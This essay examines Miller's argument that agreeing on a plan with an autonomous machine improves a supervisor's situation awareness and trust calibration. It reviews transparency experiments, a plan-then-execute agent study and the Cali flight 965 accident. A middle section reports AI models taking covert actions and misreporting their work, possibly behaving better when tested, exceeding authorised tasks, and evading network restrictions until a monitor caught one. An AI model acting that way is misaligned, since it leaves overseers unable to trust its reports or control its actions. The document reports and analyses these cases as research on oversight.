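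A cleaner experiment could give everyone the same aircraft, automation and display. Before the flight, one group would agree on the goal, plan and limits with the aircraft's software. A second would only read the finished plan, and a third would spend the same amount of time on an unrelated briefing. The aircraft would then fly the same mission for all three groups.

The experimenter would time the supervisors' answers to questions about the aircraft's reports, some of which should not fit the plan. If both informed groups answered faster than the third, knowing the plan would be enough to explain the gain. If the first group also answered faster than the second, taking part in the delegation would have a further benefit.

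To count messages, the experimenter would need a separate set of flights in which supervisors could ask the aircraft whatever they liked. The experimenter would also have to test what the supervisors knew about the mission.

Such an experiment would need more people than many of these studies had. Suppose the true difference between two groups is half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the experimenter would need about 63 people in each group, or roughly 190 for all three. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many.

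## Does knowing the machine's intent improve situation awareness?

Several research groups have tested whether people keep better track of a machine when they know what it intends. They told people the machine's intent during the mission, on a screen or by voice, whereas Miller expects much of that knowledge to come from a plan agreed beforehand. Their results support his claim only if people can use what they learned earlier as well as they use what they are told during the mission.

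### What does a plan supply at each SAT level?

A plan includes some of the information at each of the SAT model's three levels. The table shows this for the drone searching a valley for a missing hiker.

| SAT level | What the supervisor knows from the plan | What she can learn only during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State, goals and actions | The drone will search the east slope first | Where it is now and how much battery it has left |
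| 2. Reasons and constraints | It avoids the northern gorge because of strong winds | Why it has just turned back |
| 3. Predicted results | It should finish by noon | Whether fog has changed that estimate |

If the flight goes as agreed, the reasons and forecasts in the plan still hold, so the drone only has to report its current state. If the drone deviates from the plan, the supervisor needs to be told and may also need a new reason and forecast. Miller's claim therefore implies that showing reasons and forecasts during the flight should help supervisors less if they already know the plan.

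But Miller cautions that information from the higher levels is still useful during a task, because it can expose a mismatch. Suppose the drone reports that it is circling the lake because the hiker was last seen there, but the supervisor has since heard that someone saw him at the hut. The drone's position would look normal to her, but she could tell from its reason that it was using old information.

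*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the SAT model, gives a similar example. An agent makes a plan that satisfies three constraints, but the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the agent doesn't list its constraints, the operator may not realise that a better plan is possible.

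### Do people know more when the machine explains itself?

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking participants what is happening. The 2018 review describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that used this method. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers.

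Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. The first showed the robot's state, surroundings and goal. The second added the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time. The third added forecasts, such as when the robot would arrive and what resources it would use. The fourth also marked which information was uncertain.

Participants answered questions about the robot's current state equally well with all four displays. They predicted its future state better with the third display than with the first or second. They also understood its reasoning better with the third display than with the second, but not clearly better than with the first. Marking uncertainty did not improve performance further.

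These results are some evidence that expectations help people follow a machine, and a plan can supply expectations in advance. But the robot updated its forecasts as it met obstacles, whereas a forecast in a plan stays the same until someone revises it. The evidence for showing reasons is weaker, since adding them without forecasts did not help people understand the robot's reasoning.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit among professionals. In the study, 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The study used four levels of transparency, which differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data the navigators could see.

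The navigators had better situation awareness when the system was more transparent, and their mental workload did not increase. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, but they still understood the system's reasoning well if it was transparent enough. However, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn designers to be careful about adding such explanations when time is critical. Van de Merwe and colleagues did not test a briefing, which could move some of that reading to a quieter time.

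Two other experiments found no clear improvement in awareness. In the first, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, studied an earlier version of the supply robot's display. They divided 45 college students into three groups of 15:

- Group 1 saw coloured icons for the current state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications.
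- Group 2 also saw zones on the map where shelling, terrain or radio conditions could help or hinder the robot.
- Group 3 also saw how certain those zones were and what state the robot would be in at the end of the route.

The students watched six scenarios and answered each of eight questions 18 times. Group 1 had no way to answer some questions about hazards, so Boyce and colleagues left those out when comparing all three groups. They also dropped a question whose scores varied much more in some groups than in others.

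On the remaining four questions, the groups averaged 78.2, 78.4 and 76.0 per cent. A test of all four questions together found a difference between the groups (p = .014), but no follow-up comparison did. Boyce and colleagues count the combined result as partial support for their prediction that awareness would rise with each level, but the averages don't fit it, since the group with the most information scored lowest. Group 1 was best at saying which of the robot's resources were in good condition (92 per cent, compared with 86 and 87), perhaps because these students had nothing else to look at.

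In the second experiment of *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021), 45 people played a fishing game with five drones. The researchers based the game on the work of a tactical coordinator aboard a US Navy patrol aircraft, who has to listen to reports from several crew members while giving orders. Three drones reported on the fish, and two took spoken commands from the player.

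The drones gave explanations at a low, medium or high level of detail, depending on the player's group. If a drone couldn't drop its line, players in the low group heard only "Error". Those in the medium group heard that the error concerned deployment, and those in the high group also heard the cause, such as running out of a particular bait. The three groups did not differ significantly in awareness, overall fishing performance or trust, but players in the high group reported more workload than those in the low group.

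| Experiment | How participants got the information | Awareness with more information | Workload with more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Icons on a screen | Better with forecasts | No difference |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | Information on a display | Better | No difference |
| Boyce and colleagues | Icons and zones on a map | No clear improvement | No difference |
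| Bond and colleagues | Spoken reports | No difference | Higher |

The two negative results don't rule out a useful benefit. With about 15 people in a group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for a change to a display. Selkowitz and colleagues compared each person with herself, so they could detect smaller differences. Bond and colleagues also suspected that their game was too hard for ordinary players.

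### Can operators tell when the machine is wrong?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) measured decisions instead of awareness. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, they saw only the plans. The next level added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added its uncertainty about the outcome.

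The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants therefore had to notice when the agent's plan didn't match what the commander wanted.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviews five sets of experiments and gives figures from which we can work out how well they did:

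| What participants saw | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column weights the two rates by how often the agent was right. Participants who saw only the plans did little better than the 62.5 per cent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The uncertainty information helped mainly when the agent was wrong. Participants who had this information rejected about 2.4 of the three bad recommendations, compared with 2.0 when they saw the reasoning alone.

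This supports Miller's caution about mismatches. Although the participants had information about the commander's intent, they still benefited from seeing how the agent had reached its plan. A supervisor who isn't told the agent's reasons during a mission would lose that chance to catch a mistake. But the experiment can't show whether she would need those reasons as much if she and the agent had discussed the commander's intent beforehand, since the agent might then have recommended better plans.

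Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different display and separated forecasts from uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, participants again performed best with the most information, but this time they took longer to decide. The two experiments provide no direct evidence about awareness. Bhaskara points out that a more accurate understanding of the agent could lead to better decisions, but that researchers would have to measure that understanding to know.

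More explanation can also make decisions worse. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants supervised a three-vehicle convoy. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. Some participants saw only the recommendation, others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third group saw the recommendation, the reason and how old the report was.

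In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who saw the agent's reason for a recommendation accepted fewer bad recommendations than those who saw no reason. This improvement disappeared when they also saw the age of the report. An hour-old report may be out of date, but its age doesn't show whether the fog has cleared. Participants may have found this hard to judge and left the decision to the agent.

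In the second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, seeing the agent's reason had little effect on how readily they accepted bad recommendations. Individual differences mattered more. When participants saw reasons, those who had rated themselves as less prone to complacency performed better.

### What does the extra information cost?

Bhaskara's review found that more transparency did not increase reported workload in the three sets of experiments that measured workload. Bond and colleagues got a different result, as did Helldin and colleagues in an experiment on classifying targets. The 2018 review reports that Helldin's participants classified targets more accurately and trusted the system more when it showed its uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors, but they took longer and had a higher workload.

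How people receive information may explain part of the disagreement. A supervisor waiting to give an order can ignore an icon more easily than a voice. Bond and colleagues suspect that players became overloaded because the drones' long reports left them few openings to speak. If so, reporting by exception would help most when a supervisor and her machines share a voice channel.

The good workload results are also less reassuring because icons are easy to ignore. Boyce and colleagues asked students which parts of the display they had used or found useful. Of the 15 students in group 3, 12 named the icons for the robot's current state, and none named the icons for its predicted state. Their workload was about the same as in the other groups (41 out of 100, compared with 38 and 37), but this may be because they paid little attention to the forecasts. If they ignored the forecasts, the forecasts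 couldn't have improved their awareness either.

The effects on trust were even less consistent. In the study by Boyce and colleagues, group 2's average trust rose from 57.2 to 60.7 on a scale with a maximum of 77, while the other groups' averages fell slightly. The difference in these changes was barely significant (p = .045), and a second scale on trust in robots showed no such effect. On a third scale, which students completed only at the end, groups 2 and 3 reported more trust than group 1.

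Selkowitz and colleagues found that participants trusted the agent most when they saw reasons and forecasts but not uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues found that participants trusted the agent's decisions more when they saw its reasoning and uncertainty than when they saw only the plans. In the first experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants who saw only the reason made the best decisions but reported the least trust. An operator who examines an agent's recommendations more closely may find good grounds to doubt them.

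### How could researchers separate the plan from the display?

These studies are indirect evidence about intent frames because they varied what people saw or heard during a task, not what people had agreed with the machine beforehand. A supervisor who reads a machine's reasons on a screen may understand the machine as well as one who heard them in a briefing. But with the screen, she doesn't have to remember the reasons, and the machine can update them. A briefing, however, lets a supervisor ask questions and correct the plan before anything depends on it.

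The two convoy experiments come closest to testing how prior knowledge and explanation work together. The agent's reasons helped when participants knew little about the routes and made little difference when they knew more. Miller would expect this pattern if the extra knowledge had come from a plan, but participants got it from the screen during the task, and it was about the routes, not the agent's intent. The two levels of knowledge were also tested in separate experiments with different participants.

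Before the game started, Bond and colleagues gave 26 of the players a fixed set of commands and let the other 19 choose their own wording. Those who chose their own wording scored 57 per cent for fishing performance, compared with 39 per cent for the rest. They also made fewer speech errors, asked for fewer reminders and felt less frustrated.

Writing the commands may have helped these players learn what the drones could do, which resembles Miller's argument for planning together. But the players chose only the commands' wording, not goals or limits. The researchers also excluded six people from this group because technical problems made it hard for them to use basic commands. If some of them would have done badly even without those problems, leaving them out made the group look better.

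To test Miller's claim directly, an experimenter could vary both the briefing and the display. Half of the supervisors would agree on a plan with the drone, and the other half would spend the same time on an unrelated briefing. During the flight, some supervisors in each group would see only the drone's state and any deviations, and others would also see reasons and forecasts. The awareness scores below are invented to illustrate a result that would support Miller's claim.

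| Briefing | State and deviations only | Reasons and forecasts too | Gain from the fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Agreed plan | 76% | 80% | 4 points |

In this example, supervisors who agreed a plan do almost as well with the simple display as with the fuller one. If the fuller display added 18 points in both rows, the plan might still be useful, but it would not replace the explanations. The questions would also have to be hard enough to leave supervisors with a plan room to improve, because scores near 100 per cent on the simple display would hide any benefit from the fuller one.

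The experimenter would need a large sample because the prediction is about a difference between two gains. If the gains differed by half a standard deviation, the experimenter would need about 125 people in each of the four groups, or 500 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If each person used both displays, on different flights, and their two scores correlated at 0.5, about 125 people in total would be enough.

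The flights should also vary in difficulty. *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* argues that a complex environment limits how well an agent can make itself understood, and proposes changing the level of detail in the team's shared model as conditions change. In a crowded valley, for example, the drone and supervisor might agree to refer to whole slopes instead of individual turns. Testing only easy flights would miss any advantage of agreeing on the level of detail in advance.

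### Does she know it from the plan or from the world?

A supervisor may believe that a drone is on the west slope because the plan puts it there at that time, or because she has just seen its position. She may feel equally certain in both cases, but if the drone has gone elsewhere and she hasn't heard about it, the belief based on the plan is wrong. The plan makes her knowledge of the flight feel complete because it covers the whole flight.

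People often give an answer even when they have no information. Group 1 in the study by Boyce and colleagues had no display of hazards, so the correct answer to questions about them was "I don't know". But these students averaged only 37 per cent when asked which hazard the robot had last passed through, and 31 per cent when asked why its resources had fallen. The low scores suggest that many of them guessed. A supervisor with a plan has a better basis for guessing, which makes it harder for her to notice that she is guessing.

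Knowing the machine's plan can distort an awareness test. Suppose an experimenter pauses a flight ten times and asks where the drone is. The drone is on plan at nine of the pauses and has left it without reporting the change at the other. A supervisor who answers entirely from the plan scores 90 per cent without looking at the display. A colleague who doesn't have the plan but watches the display is right 80 per cent of the time. The supervisor appears more aware, but she is certain to be wrong at the one pause where the drone needs her attention, while her colleague has an 80 per cent chance of being right.

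Experimenters should therefore score supervisors' answers during unreported deviations separately from those during normal flight. They could also ask supervisors how confident they are in each answer and when they last had evidence for it. If briefed supervisors did better only while the drone followed the plan, that would show they had remembered the plan rather than kept track of the drone.

Designers can help supervisors distinguish the two kinds of knowledge. A map could show the drone's planned position as an outline and its last confirmed position as a solid mark labeled with the time. When the link is good, the two marks would nearly overlap. After twenty minutes without contact, the supervisor could still see where the drone should be, along with how long ago its position was last confirmed.

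## Does stated intent make trust more accurate?

A supervisor who knows where her drone should be, and when it last confirmed its position, still has to decide how much to rely on it. Miller (2014) argued that delegation helps her judge this more accurately. *Communicating intent to develop shared situation awareness and engender trust* (Schaefer, Straub and colleagues, 2017) has a different aim in its title, which is to increase trust. To support Miller's claim, an experiment must show that people trusted the machine more when it deserved trust or less when it didn't. An increase in trust alone isn't enough, because the machine may not deserve it.

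### Delegation as a contract

Miller observes that we often don't know what a stranger wants, so we guess from his manner or his likeness to someone we know. Delegation removes some of this guesswork. Someone who becomes a subordinate accepts a general duty to follow the supervisor's instructions, and each task specifies those instructions.

Under this contract, the supervisor can blame the subordinate only for failing to perform within the space she delegated, not for her own mistakes in the instructions. If she sends the drone to the wrong valley and it searches that valley perfectly, she has no reason to trust it less. Miller thinks it would be helpful for the subordinate to notice the mistake, but he doesn't make that part of its job. He adds that such mistakes may reduce the subordinate's trust in the supervisor.

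If the subordinate breaks the contract, the remedy depends on the cause. The supervisor can repeat an instruction the subordinate didn't receive, define a term it understood differently, or reassign a task it can't do. A supervisor who never said what she wanted can't tell these causes apart, and might replace a capable subordinate when the radio was at fault.

Miller also expects her to learn more from each task if she knows its subtasks and the abilities they require. She can then judge each of a drone's abilities separately instead of forming one overall impression. If it navigates well but takes poor photographs, she can let it sweep the valley and send another drone to photograph the hut.

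### A drone comes back early

Suppose a petrol-driven drone sets out to search a valley for an hour but lands after 40 minutes. If the supervisor never discussed fuel or set a limit, she can't tell whether a headwind used up the fuel, the software was too cautious or the fuel gauge is broken.

Now suppose she and the drone's software agreed that the drone would land with a fifth of its fuel in reserve. After it lands, she measures the fuel left in the tank and reads the drone's records.

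| What she finds | What went wrong | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the fuel left | Nothing: the drone kept the agreement | Plan shorter flights in that wind |
| Half left, and no fuel limit in the stored instructions | The drone didn't receive the limit | Have it repeat its instructions before take-off |
| Half left, because the software also kept fuel for reaching a second landing site | The two sides understood "reserve" differently | Define "reserve" |
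| Half left, although the gauge showed a fifth | The drone can't measure its fuel | Repair the gauge before the next long flight |

We can estimate the value of the agreement with invented probabilities. Suppose 90 per cent of these drones have a sound fuel system. On a one-hour search, 20 per cent of the sound drones and 80 per cent of the faulty ones return early. If the supervisor knows only that her drone returned early, her confidence that it is sound should fall from 90 to 69 per cent.

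Suppose that, among drones that return early, 95 per cent of the sound ones have a fifth of their fuel left, but only 10 per cent of the faulty ones do. If she measures the tank and finds a fifth left, she should be 96 per cent confident that her drone is sound. If she finds any other amount, she should be only 11 per cent confident.

Over many early returns, her confidence would average 69 per cent with or without the agreement, but with it she would be more confident in the sound drones and less confident in the faulty ones. A researcher who compared only average trust scores would wrongly conclude that the fuel limit made no difference.

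The drone could also give its reason for landing before it lands. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, suggest that in military work the most important time for a robot to share its intent may be when it departs from its original play. They warn that people who don't understand such a change may override it. If the supervisor ordered a drone that was low on fuel to resume its search, she could lose the drone.

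### Three routes to trust

Lee and See say that people come to trust automation through affective, analogic and analytic processes. A supervisor might trust a drone because its calm voice reassures her (affective), because an earlier drone from the same maker served her well (analogic), or because she understands how it decides when to turn back (analytic). They also say that trust guides people when a machine's complexity or an unexpected situation keeps them from fully understanding the machine.

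Miller argues that delegation provides some of the knowledge needed for the analytic route. The fuel limit, for example, lets the supervisor predict when and why the drone will turn back, but she still has to judge the quality of its gauge some other way. Miller accepts that all three routes remain in use, partly because a subordinate also acts on unstated rules that its supervisor may misjudge.

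The affective route can raise trust without giving people better grounds for it. Lyons and Havig suggest that a robot could seem more benevolent by using phrases such as "My recommended course of action is in your best interests". A designer could put the same phrase in a good robot and a bad one, so it wouldn't help anyone tell them apart. A fuel limit is more useful because the supervisor can check whether the drone stayed within it.

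Showing people a machine's intended actions can also raise trust. *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017) compared three displays laid over a driving scene. Trust rose most with a miniature of the car's surroundings that showed how the car interpreted the situation and how it was responding. Trust with a human-like chauffeur did not differ significantly from trust with a baseline display of the car's indicators. This suggests that information about the car's behaviour can matter more for trust than a human-like character, but it doesn't show that the car deserved the extra trust.

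In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) studied displays that included a car's planned manoeuvres. Their results indicated that people generally trusted automated vehicles too much. If a display raised their trust further, it would make that trust less accurate.

### Can the supervisor believe the report?

Miller thought machines had one advantage over human subordinates. He wrote in 2014 that machines, "to date at least", never pretended to follow a supervisor's instructions while pursuing other ends.

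Research on language models has since cast doubt on this. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, in about 13 per cent of tests. Further training reduced the rate to 0.4 per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that the model behaved better partly because it recognised that they were testing it.

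A year later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authority and on telling the user about its work.

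GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI would look for the root cause and reward correct behaviour in training.

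These articles all draw on the same newspaper report, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also don't establish that the model intended to mislead anyone. Miller's premise was about machines that fake compliance while pursuing other ends, and the reported behaviour fits only part of that description. The model described its work inaccurately, but it apparently exceeded its authority to finish the job its user had assigned.

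An honest error in a report can mislead a supervisor as much as a lie. Suppose she can't measure the drone's fuel and has to rely on its report. Sound drones report correctly, but every faulty drone that returns early reports that it has a fifth of its fuel left. With the same probabilities as before, she should be about 68 per cent confident that a drone returning early with this report is sound. If she assumes the report is true, she will be 96 per cent confident. Her trust would be more accurate if she and the drone had never agreed a fuel limit, because she would then have no reason to find the reported fuel level reassuring.

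### What survives if machines mislead?

The contract still gives the supervisor a standard. Someone had to define the model's authority before OpenAI could say the model had exceeded it. Miller meant his argument to cover human subordinates, who can also lie to their supervisors. He presented the honesty of machines as an additional advantage, so the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it.

The supervisor can still diagnose failures, but she must first check whether the subordinate's account is true. A drone might report that it never received the fuel limit when it had received the limit and ignored it. If she believes the report, she will repair the radio and trust the drone as much as before. To avoid this, she needs evidence the drone can't alter, such as her own measurement of the tank or a separate record of messages received.

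She can also learn which subordinate is good at which task if she can check the results herself. For example, she can judge whether a drone takes good photographs by looking at them. But if the drone's report is her only evidence that it searched the whole valley, repeated missions could make her more confident without making her judgment more accurate.

The weakest part of Miller's argument is the assumption that a supervisor can infer a subordinate's attitude from its role. She can infer what the subordinate should do, but she still has to find out whether it will. The same is true of human subordinates, so machines lose the special advantage that Miller gave them.

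Mint describes a case in which independent evidence mattered. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, so the company did not have to wait for the model to report what it had done. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

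### Do people trust the right plans?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people trusted a language-model agent accurately when they supervised it through a plan. This kind of agent uses a language model to choose and operate software tools, such as a flight-booking service. The agent in the study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, and worked in a simulation without real money.

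The 248 participants each supervised the same six tasks, in random order. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. He and colleagues divided participants into four groups:

- 63 neither edited the plan nor intervened while the agent carried it out.
- 64 could approve or change the agent's actions but could not edit the plan.
- 61 could edit the plan but could not intervene later.
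- 60 could do both.

The researchers had chosen three tasks for which the agent's original plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. We can use the figures that He and colleagues report to compare this trust with the agent's actual success in the group that could do neither:

| Task | Original plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
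|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79 and 94 per cent, while success ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. In the two groups that could read plans but not edit them, participants trusted 87 per cent of the correct plans and the same percentage of the flawed ones, so reading the plans didn't help them tell the two apart.

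Editing the plans didn't make trust more accurate either. He et al. counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the highest quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. All four groups scored about 50 per cent, the score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. On the alarm task, participants who could edit the plan were significantly worse calibrated than those who couldn't.

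Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On average, they slightly improved the flawed currency plan, but they made the flawed repair plan and all three correct plans worse.

Participants also said whether they trusted the results after the agent had finished. He et al. left out cases in which editing had lowered a plan's quality. In the remaining cases, this trust was calibrated 64 to 66 per cent of the time in each group, so intervening didn't measurably improve it. Involvement didn't change participants' general trust in the agent either, as measured by a questionnaire. People who could edit plans were less sure of themselves at the planning stage, and those who could intervene were less sure of themselves at the execution stage, but neither group was better at telling when the agent was right.

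Involvement sometimes improved the work itself. The agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary for Japan, and among participants who had not edited the plan, being able to intervene raised the success rate on this task from 6 to about 23 per cent. Over all six tasks, however, success was 54 per cent with no involvement and 56 per cent when participants could both edit the plan and intervene, and He and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Participants also reported a higher mental load when they were involved.

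People who trust an agent more don't necessarily trust it more accurately. Participants who generally tended to trust automation, or who had more experience with automatic assistants, reported more trust in the agent but were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct. The correlations with calibrated trust were −0.17 and −0.20, so the two factors explain only a small part of the differences in calibrated trust between people.

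One weakness of the researchers' measure of trust in plans is that it compares trust with the plan's quality instead of the outcome. It counts a participant as wrong for trusting the credit card plan, although the agent usually succeeded with it, and as right for trusting the Japan plan, although the agent usually failed. But the table shows that trust was also a poor guide to outcomes.

This experiment only partly tests Miller's argument. All the participants saw a plan, so the results can't show whether people judge an agent better with a plan than without one. Miller expects trust to become more accurate as a supervisor learns how a subordinate handles work she has specified. In this experiment, the tasks came from an existing dataset, and participants didn't set goals or limits of their own. They also had little chance to learn the agent's strengths, since they supervised only six tasks,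 most of them quite different from one another.

The currency task shows how a plan can mislead a careful reader. The task required two transactions, buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars, and the agent's plan put both in one step. The plan seemed complete if read as ordinary English, but the agent could turn each step into only one action, so it left out the second transaction. Most participants trusted the plan even though the researchers had explained this rule in a tutorial.

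In Miller's terms, the participant and the agent understood "step" differently. He et al. suggest showing the agent's predicted action beside each step while people are still editing the plan. Participants could then have seen that the agent would make one transaction instead of two before anything went wrong.

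## When does a shared frame mislead?

In the currency plan, "step" meant one thing to the participants and another to the agent. This is one of four ways a shared frame can fail. In each, the supervisor may receive exactly the messages she expects.

### Four faults behind a normal report

Take the drone that is searching a valley for a missing hiker, with a supervisor who hears only brief reports.

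A supervisor may wrongly assume that she and a drone share a frame. For example, she tells the drone to check the hut, meaning the one by the lake. The drone's map also shows a hut higher up, so the drone flies to that one and reports "hut checked, nobody inside". She crosses the lake hut off her list. The drone would have sent the same words from either hut, because its report doesn't say which one it checked.

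An operator and her drone may share a frame that is wrong. Suppose both treat a valley as the search area because a missing hiker left his car at its entrance, but he has walked over a pass into the next valley. The drone reports both slopes clear. Its reports are consistent with the plan but aren't evidence for it, because the drone got its search area from her. More communication between them wouldn't help unless one of them had outside information, such as a witness's account.

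A shared frame can also become outdated. Suppose the plan assumes a clear view, but cloud then covers the west slope. The drone flies its route above the cloud and reports "west slope complete", so the supervisor thinks the search is on schedule. The report is accurate about the route, but she needed to know whether flying it was still useful.

The subordinate may also keep to everything she stated and still break a rule she never mentioned. The drone covers the valley before dark, as ordered, but passes so close to a cliff that it startles two climbers on a rope. It reports only departures from what she and the drone agreed, and they agreed nothing about climbers, so it tells her only that the valley is covered. She learns that it startled the climbers when they complain.

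A failed frame sometimes causes trouble that the supervisor can see, because a code built for the wrong plan makes messages longer than they would be with no code. She is better off than if the report had looked normal, since the confusion gives her a reason to ask questions.

### How common ground breaks down

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) explains how people can go on believing that they share a frame when they don't. It calls this the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't know that he is supposed to know it, so he never asks, and the first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation. She then interprets whatever he says as if he knew, and her errors build up until something happens that she can't explain.

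Treating a colleague's silence as evidence that they have the missing information is a mistake, because a colleague who has never heard of it would also stay quiet.

In one example, Gary asks his associate Veronica to give his colleague Dave the presentation that Gary gave in Scotland, so that Dave can repeat it in Vienna. Gary means everything he used there, including the handouts for an exercise. Veronica takes "presentation" to mean the slides and sends only those. Dave confirms that he has received them, which reassures Gary. They discover the misunderstanding the day before Dave leaves, and only because Gary stops by to talk.

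Klein and colleagues use four steps described by the psychologist Herbert Clark to explain what Dave's confirmation showed. A receiver has to notice a message, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. If he acts on it correctly, he has probably understood it, but the sender can't safely assume he understood it just because he received it.

They also argue that even carefully established common ground keeps eroding, because people see different data and have different concerns. On a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami, a dispatcher rerouted the aircraft around thunderstorms with the captain's agreement. The next air traffic control centre, which lacked complete weather data, put it back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other aircraft, thought the matter was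 settled. The storms trapped the aircraft, which circled until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then decided to fly through them.

Everyone in that case had a route, but the reason for changing it wasn't passed on with the change. Adding "because of thunderstorms" would have taken a few seconds. Klein and colleagues chose incidents in which coordination broke down, so their examples are evidence of how breakdowns happen, but not of how often.

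### Flight 965

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 from Miami hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. According to Aeronautica Civil's *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, the aircraft had no fault and weather played no part.

The flight was running late, and the pilots wanted to save time. The captain handled the radio while the first officer flew. Cali's airport lies in a valley between high mountains, and its controller had no radar, so he knew the aircraft's position only from what the pilots told him.

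The controller first cleared the crew to the Cali radio beacon and asked them to report passing another beacon, Tulua, on the way. The captain understood that he could fly straight to Cali. He read the clearance back as "cleared direct to Cali", added that he would report Tulua, and asked if that was correct. The controller said it was. When the captain entered the direct course, the flight computer removed every point before Cali from the displayed route, including Tulua. Aeronautica Civil judged the read-back technically correct, since the captain had promised to report Tulua. The captain and the controller had confirmed each other's words without finding out that they had different routes in mind.

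The controller then offered the pilots a different runway, which they could approach directly from the north. The two pilots agreed to it in a four-second exchange. They now had to descend faster, find another chart and reprogram the computer.

The chart marked a beacon called Rozo, close to the runway, with the letter R. One pilot entered "R" in the computer. In the computer's database, that letter belonged to Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, more than 130 miles away. Colombia had given both beacons the same letter, and they used the same radio frequency. According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the screen offered 12 beacons, nearest first, and Rozo was not among them. To select it, the pilot would have had to type all four letters of its name. He chose the first beacon on the list, and the autopilot turned left towards Bogotá while the aircraft kept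 descending.

| Short message | What the sender meant | How the receiver took it | What would have exposed the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller: cleared to Cali, report Tulua | Follow the route through Tulua | Fly straight to Cali | "Cleared to Cali by way of Tulua" |
| Pilot, to the computer: R | Rozo, near the runway | Romeo, near Bogotá | The full name, or a check of the coordinates |
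| Captain: go to Tulua, then do the Rozo arrival? | Tulua is still ahead of us | They may have forgotten to report passing Tulua | "You should be past Tulua. What is your heading?" |

The airline already required a longer exchange for the second of these messages. Before changing course through the computer, a pilot had to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval. The two beacons are more than two degrees of longitude apart. When investigators entered "R" in a simulator, a dashed line pointed off the map to the east-northeast before they confirmed the course. The other pilot would have had good reason to object on seeing that line. The one-letter entry saved the pilots three keystrokes, and in their hurry they skipped the required check.

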